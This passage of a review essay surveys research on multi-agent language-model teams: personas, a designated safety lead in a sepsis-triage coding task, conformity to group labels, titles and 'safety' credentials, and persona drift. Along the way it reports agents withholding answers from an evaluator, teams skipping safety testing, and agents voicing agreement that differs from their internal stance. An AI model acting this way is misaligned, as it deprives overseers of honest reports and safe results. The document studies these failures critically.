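| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 57 | 6.76 | 6.78 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 101 | 104 | 7.31 | 7.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 124 | 127 | 7.56 | 7.75 |

The best mixture won in six of the eight comparisons, but in programming it won by at most three problems out of 282. The selection method could easily produce such a lead, because the researchers chose the three profiles and the winning mixture using the same problems on which they report the scores. Some of a winning team's luck also carries over to its mixtures. The models ran at temperature zero, which makes their output nearly the same each time, so a mixed team that keeps the Planner from a winning team starts with nearly the same plans, including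 any that happened to suit these problems. The researchers then had 24 more chances to find a high score. The best shared profile also benefited from luck, since it was picked from 54, and this partly offsets the mixtures' advantage. A fair test would choose the winners on one set of problems and compare them on another.

Qwen 32B's 24 mixtures solved between 103 and 127 problems, even though all of them used its three best profiles. Only 6 beat the baseline team, which solved 122 problems using a profile drawn from the model's own description of itself. Ding and colleagues did not test a team with no persona, so their results cannot show whether adding a personality is better than adding none.

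Selection also affects their finding that the team with the best shared profile solved 20 to 32 more problems than the team with the worst, depending on the model. If 54 teams each had an independent 40% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of their scores would be about eight problems, and the luckiest team would typically finish about 37 problems ahead of the unluckiest. Qwen 32B, which solved roughly this share of the problems, had a gap of 24. In the real experiment all the teams faced the same easy and hard problems, which leaves less room for luck, but a wide gap among 54 teams is still weak evidence that the profiles matter. The best profiles for one model were mostly not the best for another. The average correlation between the models' rankings of the profiles was 0.05 for programming and 0.10 for reviewing.

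The effects on how the teams worked are more convincing, because they come from averages over many profiles. Fearful teams sent a program back for revision in 76.7% of cases, and happy teams in 58.7%. The Reviewer asked for changes to a program that already passed every test in 13.0% of cases with fearful profiles and 4.3% with happy ones. Highly conscientious teams also revised more, and used about 16,100 tokens per problem, compared with 12,300 for teams low in conscientiousness. Despite the extra work, the fearful and highly conscientious teams were slightly less likely to solve a problem.

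Personality had a similar effect on discussion in Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025), *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*. Two agents labelled 579 pieces of dialogue from online mathematics tutoring, using eight categories such as "greeting" and "guiding feedback". Each agent had a bold, empathetic or balanced personality. If the two kept disagreeing, a third, neutral agent decided. The researchers tried six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

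In four of the six models, agents with different personalities were less likely to agree at once and more likely to agree after discussion. Mixing personalities had no significant effect on whether the final labels matched those of human coders, and discussion rarely improved the match either. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, agreed with the human coders on 85.5% of decisions when working alone and 81.6% as a team. The largest, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, agreed with them on 89.9% alone and 90.0% as a team.

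Borchers and colleagues also searched for combinations in which a team did better. They made 432 comparisons, and 70 showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The single agent did better in 65 of these and the team in 5, and all 5 involved the same model and the same category. Reported alone, those 5 results could have looked like evidence that teams do better.

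However, the accuracy measure was rather crude because most categories were rare. Based on the reported frequencies, an agent that never assigned any label would have agreed with the human coders about 92% of the time, more than any of the models did. A measure that gave more weight to the rare labels might have shown differences between the personality mixtures that this one missed.

The number of agents may matter more than their personalities. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a personality, a set of beliefs and an area of expertise, and varied the size of the team from one to eight. With large enough models, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the team grew. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, answered 60.8% of abstract algebra questions correctly with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. The researchers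 asked only 17 questions per subject, three times each, so the rise from two agents to four was six more correct answers out of 51. Removing parts of the profiles from teams of Llama 3.1 70B agents changed their scores, but accuracy still tended to rise and then fall as the team grew.

### Putting one agent in charge of safety

In teams of recent models, the clearest benefit of a role comes from making one agent responsible for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, using five Claude models. The task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders.

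The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people. Even a program that treated only 27 patients, all with sepsis, would spend an average of $1,445, so no program could meet both goals. The experiment measured which goal the agents favoured.

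Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The Mythos Preview team was also less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem after noticing it. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for people's tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it.

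They tried three ways of assigning responsibility. In the first, the project manager appointed one coder as safety lead, who had to make sure the complete program was safe and was allowed to change any file. In the second, the prompt made every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and told them to fix any problem they saw, whichever part it came from. In the third, coders had to report concerns to the project manager, which then decided what to do.

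Only the safety lead had a large effect, and even that was uneven with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Extra reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when instructed to look for safety problems. Shared responsibility failed even though those coders could also make changes outside their own part of the program. They had no single agent whose job was to check the whole program.

The most reliable team had a safety lead and a project manager who wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. To see why each measure helped, the researchers estimated its average gain over the ordinary team, both before and after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. If these actions explain the improvement, the adjusted gain should be close to zero.

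| Change to the ordinary team | Gain in sepsis cases caught (points) | Gain after accounting for the three actions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 3.9 |

More checking and fixing accounts for 76% of the safety lead's effect but only 6% of the document's. The document seems to have made the coders more cautious within their own parts of the program. For this analysis, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the three actions in the transcripts, and its instructions included each run's final results. It had to support each label with a quotation, but knowing the results could still have made it more likely to label something an attempted fix in a run that ended well.

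The safety score also doesn't penalize unnecessary treatment, so a program that treated everyone would get a perfect score. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as the standard for how a team should balance safety against cost, but a hospital might prefer a different balance.

The safety lead was less dependable on a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation. The ordinary team scored 3 points below the single agent with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points below it with the other models. Adding a safety lead alone helped inconsistently. Adding both the lead and the document brought most models to within a few points of the single agent, but an 8-point gap remained with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which differences in testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap between the team and the single agent. In a third set of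 tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the ethics score above the single agent's.

None of these experiments tested an agent that had the title of safety lead but no extra duties or powers, though the results for bare labels suggest that the title alone would do little. The safety lead had a task that the other coders were not assigned, and it could act on what it found. A role is most likely to help a team in this way, by assigning work, information or responsibility that the team would otherwise lack. Such assignments can also do harm, as when Yang and colleagues' Reviewer used its authority to keep answers from the evaluator.

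## How do an agent's credentials and group labels influence its teammates?

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the software let the Reviewer hold back an answer. Even without such power, an agent can gain influence if its teammates see a name, title or group label beside its messages. The label becomes part of their context, so it can affect what they write next.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes a run in which an agent with the right answer to a question voted for another agent as leader because both were Qwen models. The candidate had a wrong answer. In the next round, two Qwen agents sent the voter the same wrong answer, and it gave up its correct one. The candidate later won seven of nine votes, and the group's final answer was wrong.

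### When a title is evidence

Giving more weight to an expert can be sensible. Suppose an agent answers a yes/no question and a teammate gives the opposite answer. Let p be the probability that the agent was right before it heard from the teammate, and r the teammate's usual accuracy on such questions. If their errors are independent, the probability that the agent is right after the disagreement is

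p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

If p is 80% and r is 70%, this comes to 63%, so the agent should keep its answer. If r is 90% instead, it falls to 31%, so the agent should switch.

An agent's title should therefore influence its teammates only as far as it is evidence about r. If the immunologist Dr Ana Ruiz were a real person, her doctorate and sixty papers would be good evidence that she is right about a vaccine. But when one model plays every agent, they all have the same knowledge, and expert profiles have not reliably made them more accurate. Ruiz's title is then almost no evidence that she is right, unless it comes with a tool or laboratory results that her teammates lack. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among seven copies is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent experts.

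To test whether agents defer to a bare label, an experiment has to change only the label. Even then, an agent may change its answer for other reasons. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) separates the effect of an expert label from the agent's tendency to change its answer without outside influence and from its reaction to disagreement from an anonymous source.

### Group labels and safety credentials

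*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapts Solomon Asch's conformity experiment from the 1950s, in which people compared the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Asch's participants went along with the group in about 32% of trials.

The new version tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, including line lengths, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. The model then saw each of these questions again in a fresh context, along with the answers of seven scripted peers. All seven gave the same wrong letter without reasons, and the model had to reply with a single letter. The conformity rate is the percentage of trials in which the model switched to the peers' answer.

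Without group labels, the models conformed to their peers in an average of 13.3% of trials. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, conformed in 40.8%, while the other eleven averaged about 11%. The researchers then divided the participants into groups in three ways: Blue and Green, AI assistants and humans, or the model's own family and GPT models. Averaged over the three divisions, conformity rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to the other group.

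The colour label, which carried the least information, had the largest effect. Models in Group Blue adopted the wrong answer of a Green majority in only 4.2% of trials, while a human majority had about as much influence as an unlabelled one (11.8%). Resisting outsiders led to fewer errors here because every majority in the experiment was wrong. A model that discounts outsiders because of their colour would presumably also ignore them when they are right.

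In another version, the labels described the peers as safety-aligned or safety-audited systems, or as systems without this credential. The model conformed to a majority with the credential 23.5% of the time when it also held the credential, and 19.6% of the time when the prompt did not mention its own standing. The credential alone added about 6 points, and sharing it added about 4 more, close to the effect of belonging to the same group. A safety audit has no bearing on a logic puzzle, so the model seems to have been deferring to a label rather than using evidence.

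### Why a correct ally can backfire

In Asch's experiment, a single person who gave the right answer reduced conformity from 32% to about 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues tested this on AI models by making one of the seven peers answer correctly. When this ally had no label, it made no significant difference on average (14.1%), although models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less. The next table shows the results, as percentages of trials, when everyone had a label.

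| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally with the majority's label | Correct ally with the other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| Other group | 7.6 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| Safety credential, shared by the model | 23.5 | 20.6 | 35.8 |

The highest rate, 35.8%, came from adding a peer that gave the right answer but lacked the credential. One plausible explanation is that this peer made the label a better predictor of which answer a system gives. The label does not distinguish between answers when all seven peers are "safety-aligned", but when six aligned systems choose C and one unaligned system chooses B, the context shows a pattern of aligned systems choosing C. A model that has just been told it is safety-aligned can continue the pattern by choosing C too.

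Shared membership cannot be the whole explanation, because the ally without credentials also backfired when the prompt did not state the model's own standing. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models reject a correct message when its source has been discredited.

A similar problem could arise when a person disagrees with a group of agents. In one question, six participants labelled as AI assistants called a student's prediction about plant growth a theory, while one labelled as human correctly called it a hypothesis. Across all such questions, the models' conformity to the AI majority was 17.4% without the human's answer and 20.0% with it. This small increase disappeared when the models explained their reasoning before answering.

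### Experts, team leaders and senior clinicians

A claim of expertise has more influence than a group label. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that friends, domain experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes/no question. That answer was right half the time for each type of source. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer after nine sources had endorsed it. The first column of figures shows the range of error rates across the four models when they saw no outside answers.

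| Task | Wrong when alone (%) | Wrong after nine language models (%) | Wrong after nine experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12 | 16.0 | 36.5 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11 | 15.5 | 39.0 |
| Moral judgement | 13–38 | 38.7 | 63.9 |

Nine language models had only a modest influence on the four models' answers to reading comprehension questions, because the four would have answered some questions wrongly anyway. Nine friends had about as much influence. The word "expert" therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the source was human, but the study did not test language models described as experts.

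When a single human and a single language model disagreed, the models being tested changed their original answer in only 4% to 13% of cases. If the human was an expert, 81% to 95% of those changes were towards the human's answer, compared with 28% to 40% if the human was a friend. Favouring experts is not clearly irrational, since experts who agree are usually right and the models could not know that these experts were right only half the time.

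Job titles had a smaller effect in Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 questions, saw the answers of six simulated colleagues and then answered again. In the baseline, three colleagues gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When one colleague had a title such as "team leader", the models abandoned 20.6% of their correct answers and corrected 30.4% of their wrong ones.

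Agreement among the colleagues had a much larger effect. The models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when all six colleagues gave the same wrong answer, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six were right. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but the comparison is uneven. The right answer already had three supporters in the baseline, so unanimity added only three, whereas it added five to the wrong answer. The questions a model first got wrong were probably also harder. Results also varied widely by model. Qwen 2.5 7B followed a unanimous group in more than 95% of cases, whether the group was right or wrong, while Gemma 2 9B rarely did.

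The study also varied the number of colleagues with titles from one to five. As that number rose, the rate of switching to the answer they supported increased by about 30 percentage points when that answer was right and 28 when it was wrong. This increase can't be attributed to the titles alone, because everyone with a title gave one answer and everyone else gave the other, so each extra title also added a vote. Still, the result shows that the models followed right and wrong answers to a similar extent.

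An agent's title may influence its teammates more when the developer vouches for it in the instructions. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical team of five agents that worked in sequence. The first added risk scores to a patient's record. The second applied the medical guidelines and reached the correct plan, A. The third was a senior clinician whose profile made it favour common diagnoses and distrust "paper data", and it recommended the wrong plan, B. An auditor then checked for allergies, contraindications and dosing errors, and a summariser wrote the final plan.

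The team chose A in all ten runs where the auditor and summariser were told nothing about the clinician's standing. It chose B in all ten runs where their prompts emphasised the clinician's experience, even though those prompts also included a warning that authorities can be wrong. The correct plan and the reasons for it were available in both conditions. But the clinical inputs were the same in every run, so the results are weak evidence of how the team would handle other cases. The auditor was also told to stick to procedural checks, which gave it little scope to object.

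A title alone does not always let an agent dominate a discussion. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) randomly labelled one agent in each group the "instructor" and the others "students", and gave them all the same task information. The instructor did not simply take over, and the label did not help groups use the instructor's answer when it was correct. These agents talked over several turns, whereas Soffer's peers gave only an answer letter. A title may matter less when agents can also read each other's arguments.

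### Status and track record

If a title matters only as a sign of accuracy, direct information about accuracy should matter more. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested this on three small open models. Each model had already given an answer and then read a peer's argument for a different one. A note described the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The researchers measured the change in

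m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

where Y is the peer's answer and X is the model's earlier one. Replacing a poor record with a strong one multiplied the odds of Y over X by about 1.8 in Qwen 3.5 9B, 2.4 in Llama 3.1 8B and 6.7 in Gemma 4 E4B. Replacing the member of the public with a professor multiplied them by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

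It makes sense to give a track record more weight than an academic title, but both were only phrases in the prompt. An agent that invents a good record could therefore gain more influence than one that invents a professorship.

### When the agent in charge has a personality

The agent that makes the final decision does not need to persuade anyone, so its persona can affect the team's result directly. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a spine surgery department in which seven agents, mostly running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, discussed 20 published cases of wear in the neck compressing the spinal cord. They generated the case reports and risk assessments once and reused them word for word. They changed only the prompts of the deputy and the chair, which made the decision.

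The chair had either no persona or one of three. A consultative chair had to ask junior colleagues for their opinions, an autocratic chair had to rule quickly and dismiss objections, and an avoidant chair had to magnify risks, seek more evidence and shift responsibility to the family. Each version ran three times on each of the 20 cases, for a total of 60 runs per version. In the table, the first two columns of figures are percentages of runs and the last two are percentages of cases.

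| Chair | Operate now | Surgery intended, now or later | All three runs agree | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Consultative | 52 | 100 | 40 | 25 |
| Autocratic | 93 | 100 | 85 | 81 |
| Avoidant | 2 | 88 | 90 | 86 |

The personas mainly changed the timing. The avoidant chair nearly always asked for more tests first, and chose non-surgical treatment in only 3% of runs, even though its profile included an instruction to prefer that option.

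The last two columns show the trade between consistency and bias. The autocratic chair decided to operate now in 56 of its 60 runs and asked for tests in the other four. If it had made these decisions at random in the same proportions, three runs of a case would all agree with probability

(56/60)³ + (4/60)³ ≈ 81%

The actual figure of 85% is barely higher. The chair was consistent because it gave nearly every patient the same answer, not because it got better at telling cases apart. Some clinical systems treat agreement between repeated runs as a sign of reliability. By that standard, the autocratic and avoidant chairs would both look very reliable, even though they reached opposite conclusions about most patients.

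One case was a 75-year-old man with worsening gait, whose symptoms could have come from his neck or from excess fluid in the brain. The chair without a persona reached a different decision in each of three runs. The autocratic chair chose neck surgery every time and never mentioned the fluid. In the published report, doctors performed neck surgery first, but the man's gait kept worsening, and a year later they put in a shunt to drain the fluid. The case does not prove that any of the chairs was right, and Bai and colleagues did not treat the published decisions as correct answers. But disagreement between runs can be a useful warning that a case is difficult, and a strong persona can remove it.

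In many of these cases the chair was doing nearly what its profile told it to do, so the researchers also wrote profiles that described only the chair's traits and motives. With these profiles, the autocratic chair operated immediately in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant chair in 15%. The differences from a chair without a persona were 57% and 76% as large as they were with the original profiles. The autocratic chair given only traits still made backup plans, which the one given rules often left out.

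Instructions on how to treat the chair reduced the deputy's objections much more than a description of the chair did. When the deputy was instructed to blunt its disagreement with an autocratic chair, its objections fell from 3.4 to 1.0 per run. When it was told only that the chair could take disagreement as a personal challenge, it still raised 3.0 objections per run. Because the deputy's prompt changed along with the chair's, the experiment cannot fully separate the two prompts' effects on the final decision.

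The main effects also appeared when GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, acted as chair and deputy. In ten cases, each run once per condition, it operated immediately in 80% with the autocratic persona, 0% with the avoidant persona and 50% with neither persona.

### Hiding labels

If labels distort a discussion, one remedy is to remove them. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied debates in which agents exchange answers and revise them. They removed the markers that distinguish an agent's own earlier answer from a peer's, so that the agent could not weigh the answers by author. They found that agents uncritically adopted a peer's view far more often than they clung to their own.

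Agents can also give their own words extra weight. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's text as the model's own earlier answer, without changing a word, the odds of that answer rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Anonymity should reduce both biases, but it does not remove the pressure to agree with a majority. The models in Soffer's study still conformed in 13.3% of trials when no agent had a label.

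Hiding identities also removes useful information. An agent can't tell which teammate has access to the laboratory results, which one has been repeatedly wrong or which answers come from copies of the same model. A safety lead is of little use if the coders don't know which agent to warn. A developer could show the labels when assigning work and hide them only when agents compare answers, though the content of a message may still reveal who wrote it.

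### Reasoning before seeing peers

When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering with a letter, conformity without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. With reasoning, conformity was 8.1% when the majority came from the model's own group and 5.6% when it came from the other group, and neither rate differed significantly from the 6.7% without labels. They did not test whether reasoning also weakens the influence of safety credentials. The models saw their peers' answers in the prompt before they started to reason, so the experiment did not test what happens when models form a view independently.

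An agent may settle on an answer when it reads its peers' messages, before it writes out any reasoning. Batra and colleagues tested this on answers that changed during a debate by making the model answer immediately after reading the other agents' messages. Depending on the model, 49% to 65% of these immediate answers matched the one it would give after writing out its reasoning. For agents that changed their answers without seeing any peers' messages, the figure was 13% to 35%.

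Qu et al. had models reason both before and after seeing their colleagues' answers. When all six colleagues were wrong, the models abandoned 36.5% of their correct answers, down from 63.9%. But they also corrected fewer of their own mistakes when the colleagues were right, perhaps because their earlier reasoning was still in the context and supported the original answer. Asking the models to reconsider at the end also reduced both kinds of change. They abandoned 41.2% of their correct answers, down from 63.9%, and corrected 33.4% of their mistakes, down from 52.7%.

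A stricter version collects every agent's first answer and takes a vote before anyone sees the others. This loses whatever the agents could have learned from each other. In Batra's experiments that was very little, since three rounds of debate between copies of the same model improved on the initial vote by at most 1.2 percentage points. Debate also made unanimous wrong answers 3 to 7 points more common than when agents reconsidered alone. The researchers estimated how many independent voters a team of three was worth as

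n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures. With no correlation the team is worth three voters, and with perfect correlation it is worth one. After twelve rounds of debate, the teams were worth 1.02 to 1.07. A team whose members hold different facts would lose much more by voting early, because no single agent would have seen all the evidence.

### Weighting agents by measured reliability

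The third remedy is to judge agents by their past results instead of their titles. *Σ-Mem* (2026) describes a memory that records how trustworthy each agent has been on each kind of task and updates the record as outcomes come in. A central model uses this record to decide how to combine the agents' answers. The software has to keep the scores itself, since any agent could claim a good record in a message.

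Such a system needs outcomes that someone can check, and it has no evidence to use when an agent is new or the work changes. Better information about teammates also may not improve the team's answers. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026) found that agents' memory of their peers affected which ones they consulted, but it detected no gain in accuracy.

A score also leaves out the evidence in the current message. An agent that is usually wrong about treatment may be the only one to notice that the patient is allergic to the drug. Qu and colleagues therefore recommend checking each proposed answer against the task before considering how many agents support it or how reliable they have been.

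## Does an agent keep its persona when it works with other agents?

An agent that gives in to its teammates may abandon a correct answer. If its job is to represent a country, a customer or a profession, it may also stop doing so.

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo agents keep their personas, using questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union within ten years. Each agent had a national persona, such as Bulgarian or Italian, and first answered in private. The researchers dropped agents whose answers did not fit the survey results for their country. Groups of five then discussed the question, with instructions either to defend their views in a debate or to collaborate. Another agent chose who spoke next and summed up the group's answer at the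 end. Each of the five then answered again in private.

### Conformity, confabulation and impersonation

Baltaji and colleagues looked for three kinds of failure:

- Conformity: during the discussion, the agent voices an opinion that fits its teammates' but differs from its private answers both before and after.
- Confabulation: the agent's final private answer matches neither its first answer nor any position from the discussion.
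- Impersonation: the agent speaks as someone else. In the debate about Ukraine, for example, the Spanish agent began a message with "As the French agent".

This definition of conformity is narrower than usual because it leaves out agents that permanently give up their answer. In debates that began with four agents against one, 46% of the lone dissenters gave a different private answer afterwards. Of those who changed, 88% adopted the group's final answer, so about 40% of all lone dissenters ended up agreeing with the group. With instructions to collaborate, 51% changed their answer. Having an ally made little difference, unlike in Asch's experiment with people. When a debate began with three agents against two, 44% of the minority changed their answer.

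Disagreement does not explain all of these changes. Even when all five agents started with the same opinion, 15% gave a different one after the debate. GPT-3.5 may give unstable answers to some questions, and the experiment had no condition in which agents answered twice without a discussion. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) included such a condition in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They gave five GPT-4o agents difficult multiple-choice questions and selected those on which the agents disagreed. When each agent reconsidered alone, without seeing the others' answers, it changed its answer in 37% of cases.

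The same problem affects a more surprising result. Agents that opened a discussion sometimes changed their opinion after seeing only who the other participants were. Baltaji and colleagues interpret this as conformity to expected pressure. But it happened more often in groups with more varied opinions, and these groups were probably discussing questions on which GPT-3.5's answers vary anyway.

Impersonation occurred about once in every 200 messages during collaboration. It was often a reaction to a nationality mentioned in the previous message. The researchers searched for phrases such as "As an X agent", so they would have missed an agent that took on another country's viewpoint without announcing it. Confabulation accounted for 1.1% of final opinions after debates and 1.6% after collaboration, and some of it could be random variation in the model's output.

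### Did debate make the personas less stable?

Most of Baltaji and colleagues' measurements show less inconstancy when agents were instructed to debate, although their abstract says these instructions increased it. Confabulation and impersonation were both rarer in debates, though the paper gives two different rates for impersonation, 0.018% of messages and one in 2,000. Lone dissenters also changed their private answers less often after a debate, and agents that opened a debate were less likely to change their opinion at the start.

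The evidence for the abstract's claim comes from the conformity measure. Among lone dissenters who kept their private opinion, a reported 73% voiced a different one during debates, compared with 62% during collaboration. The rate was also higher in debates for every other kind of minority.

These figures may be mislabelled. The same column gives a rate of 84% for debates in which all five agents started with the same opinion. If the label is right, most of those agents argued against a view the whole group shared and then returned to it in private. The figures would make more sense as the share of agents that voiced the same opinion in public and in private. In that case, debate would have made minority agents more consistent, in line with the other measures. Confirming this would require checking the transcripts.

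Newer models seem to change their opinions much less. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, used 50 questions from the same survey collection and models including three versions of GPT-5.6. The agents had no national personas but were told at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. They reported strong agreement with their partner in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons, an agent's last answer matched its first. These agents could see everyone's initial answers throughout the debate, which may have helped them stay consistent.

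Tone is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent has changed its position, and its public statements can overstate or understate the change. *Silent Dissent* (2026) describes agents that join a majority while their activations still represent the premise behind their original answer. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) compares each agent's public stance with its private answer at every turn. Its agents adopted a falsehood in private but rarely endorsed it in public.

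### Customers that start to sound like sellers

Agents take over a partner's role much more often than they announce the wrong nationality, which was rare even in GPT-3.5, and newer models do it too. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) paired a customer agent with a seller agent to book a hotel room, buy a car or arrange supplies. Each agent had its own goal, tools and private information. In one conversation, the customer agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent then accepted.

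The researchers call this echoing. They used GPT-4o to detect it in the transcripts, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150. Across the three kinds of deal, the rate of echoing ranged from 2% to 10% for GPT-5 and from 64% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It started after seven or eight turns on average. The researchers looked for echoing only in conversations that ended in a completed deal, which were about 93% of the total, so a test that checks only whether the deal was completed would miss every case they found.

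Reasoning helped only a little, with average echoing rates of 32.8% for models that used it and 37.7% for those that did not. More reasoning effort made no difference. Some prompts also included an explicit warning that the customer agent was not responsible for the hotel's business success, but Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed at least 64% of the time with every version of the prompt.

Changing the message format so that agents had to state their role in a separate field with every message worked better, lowering the rate to 9%. This result covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because Gemini 2.5 did not support the format together with tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates in the main experiment, so comparing the 9% with the overall average exaggerates the benefit.

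### What models converge on when no person takes part

In long conversations, two models can lose their disagreement as well as their roles. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including school uniforms and the death penalty. They used system prompts to tell one agent that it "intrinsically" believed the case for a proposal and to give the other the case against. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. Most of the models were small or mid-range, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

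The debates became friendlier and less argumentative. Average agreement, which a judge model scored from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three. Direct rebuttals fell from 16% of the content to 6%. The language became more positive and relied less on evidence and logic.

Each model also had its own way of ending conversations. Two copies of GPT-4o mini repeatedly praised each other's commitment. Nemotron repeated slogans word for word, and GPT-4.1 nano kept paraphrasing the same statement about responsible citizenship. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself, while Claude Opus 4.5 ended one exchange with phrases such as "Stillness shared" and "Here."

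Ko and Geiping argue that these endings form separate, stable regions, which they call attractors. They converted each final message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each model A, they then divided the average squared distance between its endings and those of the closest other model, B, by the spread of A's own endings. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation, and every model passed. But the score can't be lower than 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points is the sum of their spreads, W(A) and W(B), and the squared distance D² between their centres, so

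S = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A)

This value is above 1 even if both models end in exactly the same place. A better test is the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap. Grouping the endings by model gave a score of 0.07, which is higher than chance would produce but means the regions overlap heavily.

The evidence that models influence each other's style is easier to interpret. Other models devoted 15 percentage points more of their content to commenting on the conversation when they debated Claude Haiku than when they debated copies of themselves. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Claude questioned whether it and Gemini had really tested their consensus. Gemini praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the discussion too.

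The conversations ended in similar model-specific ways whether the agents had opposing roles or were both neutral "discussants". The agents also rated their own stance after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to become more neutral whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT agents that started as opponents became more supportive. Grok kept a strong stance, so the choice of model may matter more than the assigned side.

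The personas were only one-sentence beliefs, though, and a fuller profile might last longer. The agents also had to keep talking for 20 turns, even if they had run out of things to say. Claude Haiku's messages often included phrases that close a conversation, so some of the late politeness may come from agents that could not end the conversation.

*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tested personas with more receptive or more resistant styles of discussion. These prompts could keep agents from converging on one stance, but they had only small and inconsistent effects on how many of the original facts remained at the end of the discussion. A team can therefore lose the evidence behind its members' opinions even when those opinions still differ.

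### Fifty agents with memories

A 20-turn debate is short compared with the run of an agent that keeps notes and meets the same partners again. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) built a world for 50 agents, each with a different persona. The agents ran on Qwen 3.5 122B, an open model from 2026, and had no task. They could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces, and each chose what to record in its own memory. An agent woke when it received a notification or had been inactive for 30 minutes. It could then read, reply, post, add to its memory or stop.

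The researchers ran this world ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total. At regular checkpoints they copied every agent, including its memory, and gave the copy a personality test of 40 tasks, which produced 105 measurements. The original agents carried on without any record of the tests.

The agents' personas remained visible in what they wrote. Alisch and colleagues passed the messages through another model and projected its activations onto directions for 241 traits, most from the work on the Assistant Axis. An agent's personality scores from the start of the run, when its memory was empty, predicted its average level on 199 of these traits, but on only 2 of 11 emotions. The agents therefore kept many of their personality differences through days of contact, while their emotional tone depended on other things.

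### Swapping memories

In a separate world, the researchers added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then made copies that paired an ordinary agent's persona with the authoritarian agent's memory, or the authoritarian agent's persona with an ordinary agent's memory. Each copy took the personality battery.

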